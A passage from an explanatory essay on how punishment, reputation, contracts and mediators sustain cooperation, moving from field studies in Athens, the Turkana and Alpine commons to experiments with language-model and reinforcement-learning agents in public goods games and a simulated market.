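Passengers responded to 35 of the 300 violations (11.7 percent). The rate was 19.3 percent for blocking an escalator and only 4 percent for littering, although the rule against littering was better established. In questionnaires, people said they feared retaliation and thought litterers were more likely to retaliate. Self-interest may also have contributed, since a passenger who tells someone to move can then get past, but gains almost nothing by rebuking a litterer.

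With a 4 percent chance of a rebuke each time, a person would have to litter about 17 times to have an even chance of being rebuked at least once. That is a weak deterrent, yet most people in Athens obeyed both rules. Nikiforakis thinks many had absorbed the rule against littering early in life, but that the small risk of a confrontation might be enough to deter others.

In a later experiment, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach found that strangers punished offenders both directly, by confronting them, and indirectly, by refusing to help them. People confronted offenders less often when they had the chance to withhold help, and nobody rewarded those who did confront an offender. Guala's account would predict this, since withholding help is easier and safer.

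Staged violations give the best evidence of how strangers react, because the experimenters choose when the violation happens and bystanders act as they normally would. They can't show how much people would litter if nobody ever objected, because researchers can't remove the possibility of a rebuke from a city. A study of American voters by Alan Gerber and colleagues came closer to varying the threat. Telling people that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted raised turnout by 8 percentage points. The researchers created that threat, however, so the result shows that people fear exposure but not whether their neighbours would go to the trouble of exposing them.

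### Deserters among the Turkana

Warfare without a state is a hard test of whether people can enforce cooperation with little effort or risk. The Turkana, herders in East Africa, have no central authority, but several hundred men may join a raid, many of whom are not related and do not normally deal with one another. Each man would be safer staying at the back or going home, and the group would still benefit from the others' fighting.

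Mathew and Boyd (2011) collected data on Turkana raids and found that some men deserted or showed cowardice, and that communities punished them. The community first discusses whether the man has done wrong. If they decide that he has, men of his own age group beat him or he has to pay a fine, and the people who punish him are not the ones he endangered.

Bowles and colleagues regard this as costly third-party punishment, because punishing takes time and effort and may damage valuable relationships. Guala replied that the version of the paper he had read contained no analysis of those costs, and that joint decisions and fines would keep them low. The evidence supports Guala on this point. It also supports Mathew and Boyd's more important claim that a large group of men who are mostly not close to one another can punish free-riders without a government.

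Records of past Turkana raids show who punished whom and for what, but they give only indirect evidence that punishment keeps men fighting, because there is no otherwise identical group of Turkana without punishment to compare them with. Men might also fight for cattle, for status or out of loyalty to their friends.

### Commons that lasted for centuries

Elinor Ostrom studied what long-lasting systems for sharing pastures, fisheries, forests and water have in common. She found that their users monitor one another and impose graduated sanctions. Someone who breaks a rule first gets a gentle reminder, perhaps two. If shame doesn't work, the penalties become steadily more expensive, and the last may be severe.

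Laboratory fines lack this gradual start. A reminder takes almost no effort to give and does little harm to someone who has made a mistake or been wrongly accused. People have reason to heed it because a heavier penalty may follow. In her reply to Guala, Ostrom recalled being puzzled by punishment in the field, which game theory could not explain, and this led to her experiments with Walker and Gardner. Players in those experiments took blind revenge, but she had found few cases of it in the field, where people usually agreed on the rules before enforcing them.

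Between about 1200 and 1800, villages in Trentino, in the Italian Alps, wrote charters to protect their common pastures. Marco Casari studied more than 200 villages in the region. Their charters prevented members from selling their rights to the pasture and required more than a simple majority to admit newcomers, so families could expect to deal with each other for generations. Guards patrolled the fields and kept a third of any fine they collected. They therefore made money by punishing, whereas a punisher in the four-player game pays 4 tokens to take 12 from someone else. Members who reported offences received a similar reward, and a local court settled disputes. Guards collected most fines from outsiders and few from members.

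Small and remote villages, where people could already watch one another, were slower to adopt charters. This suggests that villages wrote charters when informal enforcement was not enough. The effect of charters is therefore hard to measure, because villages that had them faced different problems from those that didn't. Ostrom's case studies have the same weakness. Groups that can agree on graduated sanctions may be good at cooperating for other reasons, and people who use a healthy forest have more reason to guard it.

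Casari offers a modern case of costly private punishment from Trentino. He reports that two people apparently cut down 1,800 young grapevines one night, causing thousands of euros in damage, and that the same community had seen seven similar attacks in five years. Guala replied that the vandals might have been enforcing a norm, but might equally have been jealous neighbours.

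## Experiments with AI agents

Companies now use software agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to trade, negotiate and write code, often alongside other agents. When agents share a budget or a limited online service, each can free-ride on the restraint of the rest. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how programs that collect AI training data have knocked websites offline by competing to download from them. Developers therefore have a practical reason to learn whether fines, reputations or rules can keep a group of agents cooperating. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses agents' behaviour in cooperation games, one of them with sanctions, to predict how well they will work as a team.

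Other researchers take the riskier approach of using agents as cheap substitutes for human participants. Language models learn from text that includes accounts of public goods experiments, so an agent that fines a free-rider may be reproducing behavior from those accounts. Its tokens also buy nothing, so it sacrifices nothing when it pays to fine someone. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 100-round game in which people earned 212 units on average with a fixed partner and 157 with changing partners. A Qwen model cooperated every time and earned 300 in both cases. All five models earned more than people did when partners changed, so they would have poorly predicted how people treat strangers.

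### The choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had done with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds under the same payoff rules as the human players. Each token spent on a fine took three tokens from the recipient, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. The agents could not exchange messages, and the prompt did not give them a goal.

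The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Five of the nine versions, listed last in the table, were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – |
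| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

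Every reasoning model gave less than every non-reasoning model, but reasoning may not have been the cause. All five reasoning versions came from OpenAI, and o3-mini gave more when it reasoned for longer. Two of the five, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, were run only once, while the rest were run five times each.

People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse. This may be partly because groups like Llama's contained almost no free-riders to punish.

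Earnings roughly indicate how much agents punished. Without punishment, an agent earns on average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token it contributes, because rewards only transfer tokens between agents. Each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total earnings by 4. GPT-4o never punished and earned almost exactly what this formula predicts. Llama would have earned 51.2 without punishment but earned 46.8, which implies that each agent spent about one token per round on punishment. At high effort, o3-mini would have earned 47.5 but earned 37.0, less than the 40 tokens agents earn if nobody contributes or punishes.

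### Do reasoning models still contribute less?

In newer models, the gap largely disappears when the prompt tells agents to earn as much as they can. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models this instruction in four one-shot dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game. The newer models, including Qwen3-30B and a version of Gemini 3 Flash that did not use reasoning, nearly always chose the selfish action. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the other games but free-rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game. GPT-4o had given two thirds of its tokens in the 15-round game, where the prompt set no goal.

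Many newer models contribute when the prompt doesn't give them a goal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five current commercial models in a game where six players must together pay 120 units into a pool or risk losing their savings. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and paying in could not raise their earnings. Most of them gave less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered. The experiment had no punishment stage.

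Reasoning models respond more strongly to a partner's behaviour than other models do. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Models without reasoning showed the same pattern more weakly. *SODE* (2026) also found that reasoning models adapt more to their partners, but often calculate the payoffs of a single turn and defect even when many turns remain. This responsiveness could make fines work better on reasoning models, but none of these newer experiments tested that by offering agents a group with sanctions.

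### Punishment in the four-player game

Experiments that include punishment give little sign that it helps. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, copied the design of the 16-city experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. The players were six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

| Parameters, in billions | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
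| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At every size, agents gave slightly less in the last round when they could punish. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

At three of the six model sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones, similar to the antisocial punishment in Athens and Muscat. Revenge does not explain this, because agents that lost tokens to punishment in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. Only the largest model mostly punished low contributors. Teo treats the targeting as a secondary finding that needs replication, since it changed with model size and prompt wording. The program that read the agents' answers also counted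 any answer it couldn't interpret as no punishment, so agents probably punished more than was recorded.

Qwen 2.5 is an old and fairly small model family, but Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found much the same with twelve open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) from several developers. Punishment lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

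The typical agent spent 2.5 points a round on punishment. At 3 to 1, this destroys 10 points per agent, including the 2.5 spent, while moving from no contributions to full contributions gains each agent only 12. A group that punished this much would have to cooperate almost perfectly to break even.

Agents may also fail to use punishment because they can't agree on how. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview never cooperated in a repeated public goods game with a punishment stage, but always cooperated once they could exchange messages. Chat also raised the predicted earnings of human groups with punishment in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment.

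### Prompts, remembered experiments and groups of copies

Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the rule being tested. Teo described the same sanction to agents as a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". With the 14-billion-parameter model, last-round contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens for "points" to 10.7 for "punishment". This 4.8-token gap was larger than the 2.2-token gap between games with and without the sanction. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking another model to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99. The number of past rounds shown in the prompt can also matter. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown one past round and 25 percent when shown 80, while Gemma-3-12B always cooperated.

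Training data that describe these games are harder to correct for. Bin Tareaf tested whether models were relying on remembered results by changing the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points. A player then earns the most points by rejecting every offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so, and it was the only one with reasoning training. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to where people start accepting offers in the ordinary game.

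A similar effect is plausible in public goods games. Eight of eleven models began by contributing within ten percentage points of the human average, which is about half of the endowment, but none matched people in the last round. Contributions fell over the ten rounds in only one of the eleven. A model would produce this pattern if it had learned the well-known opening figure but had nothing like the disappointment that makes people give less. But half is also an obvious choice without any knowledge of the experiments.

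Repeating a run doesn't solve the problem of small samples either, because copies of one model tend to behave alike, while different models vary so much that a result from one is a poor guide to another. According to Teo's summary, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as often as the least cooperative.

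Experiments on groups of copies of the same model probably also overstate how well agents will cooperate, because agents from different companies will meet in mixed groups. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that models cooperate more with models similar to themselves, including in a public goods game. When Huynh and colleagues mixed models, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group miss its target if the others contributed exactly their fair share.

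### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways other than fines to make cooperation worthwhile. In some games the agents met the same partners repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. In others they met new partners every round and saw records of those partners' past behaviour. The other two, contracts and mediation, work within a single round.

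A contract commits players to pay each other depending on what they do. Suppose the players in the four-player example sign one under which anyone who gives less than 20 tokens pays 5 to each of the others. A lone free-rider then ends with 44 − 15 = 29 tokens, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. Each contributor receives 5 and also ends with 29. The transfers are the same as in Falkinger's tax scheme at a rate of 0.75, but the players adopt them by agreement.

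Such a contract avoids the second-order free-rider problem because contributors gain tokens by enforcing it. A peer punisher spends 4 tokens on a fine that destroys 12, while a contributor under the contract collects 5 tokens and nothing is destroyed. Enforcement doesn't depend on anger, and players don't have to pay into a fund when everyone cooperates.

If the contract bound only those who signed, a player could free-ride by refusing to sign, earning 44 tokens while the other three contributed. Making the contract take effect only if all four accept it prevents this. If one player refuses, nobody has a contract, and a selfish player then earns 20 tokens instead of the 32 earned with one.

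A mediator is a third party that chooses for players who delegate their decision to it. It could announce that it will contribute 20 tokens for each player if all four delegate, and nothing if anyone refuses. Each player then earns 32 by delegating, and at most 20 by refusing while the others delegate. Here too, nobody has to pay for punishment, because withholding contributions saves tokens. The weakness, as with grim trigger, is that a single refusal ends cooperation for everybody.

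The agents had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. They could still reject the contract or refuse to delegate to the mediator. The table gives average scores over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone is selfish and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

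| Arrangement | Average score | After the better-earning models spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Records of partners and of their past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Records of partners only | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, rational players could sustain full cooperation under any of these arrangements. When records cover only the partners themselves, though, the proof covers only Nash equilibrium, not the stricter subgame perfect equilibrium. Everyone acting selfishly is also an equilibrium, so theory does not predict which arrangement will work best in practice.

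Reputation did badly because agents gained so little from a good record. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The students in Milinski's experiment, by contrast, helped contributors and withheld help from free-riders, so a good record was valuable.

Contracts were especially reliable in the public goods game, where 94 percent of the proposals made contributing at least as profitable as free-riding, whatever the others did. They did not always divide the gains fairly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.56.

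The last column shows the results of applying the replicator dynamics from the evolutionary models. Without any arrangement, this process removed the little cooperation there was. Willis and colleagues found something similar when models wrote strategies and 512 simulated users copied those that earned more. Selfish strategies took over in groups of 64. The public fund doubled contributions, so each token returned 0.5 to its giver in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, which made free-riding much more tempting. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulations, the same process helped cooperation when there was repetition, a mediator or a contract, because cooperating had become the profitable choice and models that kept defecting died out.

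Each combination of models ran only three times, but the differences between arrangements are large and come from tens of thousands of decisions. The bigger limitation is that the software enforced contracts and mediators perfectly and for free. Outside the simulation, someone has to check who contributed and make defaulters pay, and people can free-ride by leaving that work and expense to others.

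### A market with cheats

Ng and Shen (2026) compared sanctions with contracts and mediation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to trade. In any trade, an agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to care only about their own total. After round 50, they began adding programs that always cheated, and by round 151 these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

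| Arrangement | Honest agents' total over 200 rounds | Rounds 1–50, before any cheats arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator for individual trades | 1,556 | 359 |
| Agents can cut ties and form new ones | 1,352 | 339 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 1,288 | 318 |
| Messages only | 1,209 | 318 |
| Contracts between two traders | 1,130 | 271 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | 283 |
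| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 | 206 |
| Costly sanctions, 3 to 1 | 685 | 189 |

Costly sanctions came last, well behind a market in which agents could only talk. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding, but that can't be the whole explanation. If agents had simply not punished, they would have earned about as much as agents who couldn't punish. Instead they earned 41 percent less even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no programmed cheats to punish. They may have wasted resources on fines, as Bin Tareaf's agents did, or traded less for fear of them. Chance could also have played a part, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, with a single model.

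Mediation was free to use, and once both sides had handed a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. Contracts offered similar protection but did worse than talk alone, the opposite of their result in *CoopEval*. There, one vote settled a contract for the whole game, whereas in the market two agents had to propose, review and sign a new contract for each deal, and many offers expired or were refused. Agents made 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages only. They also broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due and accepted the penalty. A contract seems to help most when one agreement covers many people for a long time.

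Cutting ties with free-riders came second. Ng and Shen also cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19 to 85 percent when agents could see reputations and drop uncooperative partners. Guala says people in small societies similarly avoid free-riders.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Before language models, researchers mostly studied cooperation among agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn it more reward. Tewolde and colleagues point out that such agents tend to end up defecting when each is trained for its own reward in one-shot dilemmas.

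In 2023, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues published a design for AI agents that see every act of punishment in their group and learn from it to predict which behaviour the group will disapprove of. The designers also gave each agent an internal reward for punishing in line with the group. Shared norms emerged, and under some conditions they made the group better off. The internal reward assumes away the second-order problem of why anyone would punish, much as Fehr and Schmidt do by assuming that enforcers dislike unequal earnings. People who build agents can add such a reward because they can choose what an agent values. Joel Leibo, one of the designers, later worked with Willis and colleagues on language-model agents that were anonymous and could not punish. When these agents copied the best earners, large groups became selfish.

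In a 2022 experiment, Raphael Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design a rule for sharing out the proceeds of a common fund. People with unequal endowments chose how much to invest in the fund. The researchers first trained programs to imitate how people played and voted, then searched for the rule that would win the most votes. The rule they found paid people according to the share of their endowment they had invested, and returned very little to those who had invested less than about half. New groups of people then played under this rule and under rules designed by humans, and a majority voted for the learned one.

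Free-riders lost money under this rule, but no player had to pay to punish them, and the money went to other players instead of disappearing. Because people voted on the rules, this is better evidence about human preferences than experiments in which language models stand in for people. However, participants chose between rules that a computer applied without error, in a game lasting a few minutes.

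In an experiment published in 2025, Koster and colleagues went on to study a shared resource that can run out. A learned rule again sustained cooperation among human players, partly by giving free-riders less for a while and then letting them back in. The researchers then wrote a simpler version that they could explain to the players, and it was more popular than the original.
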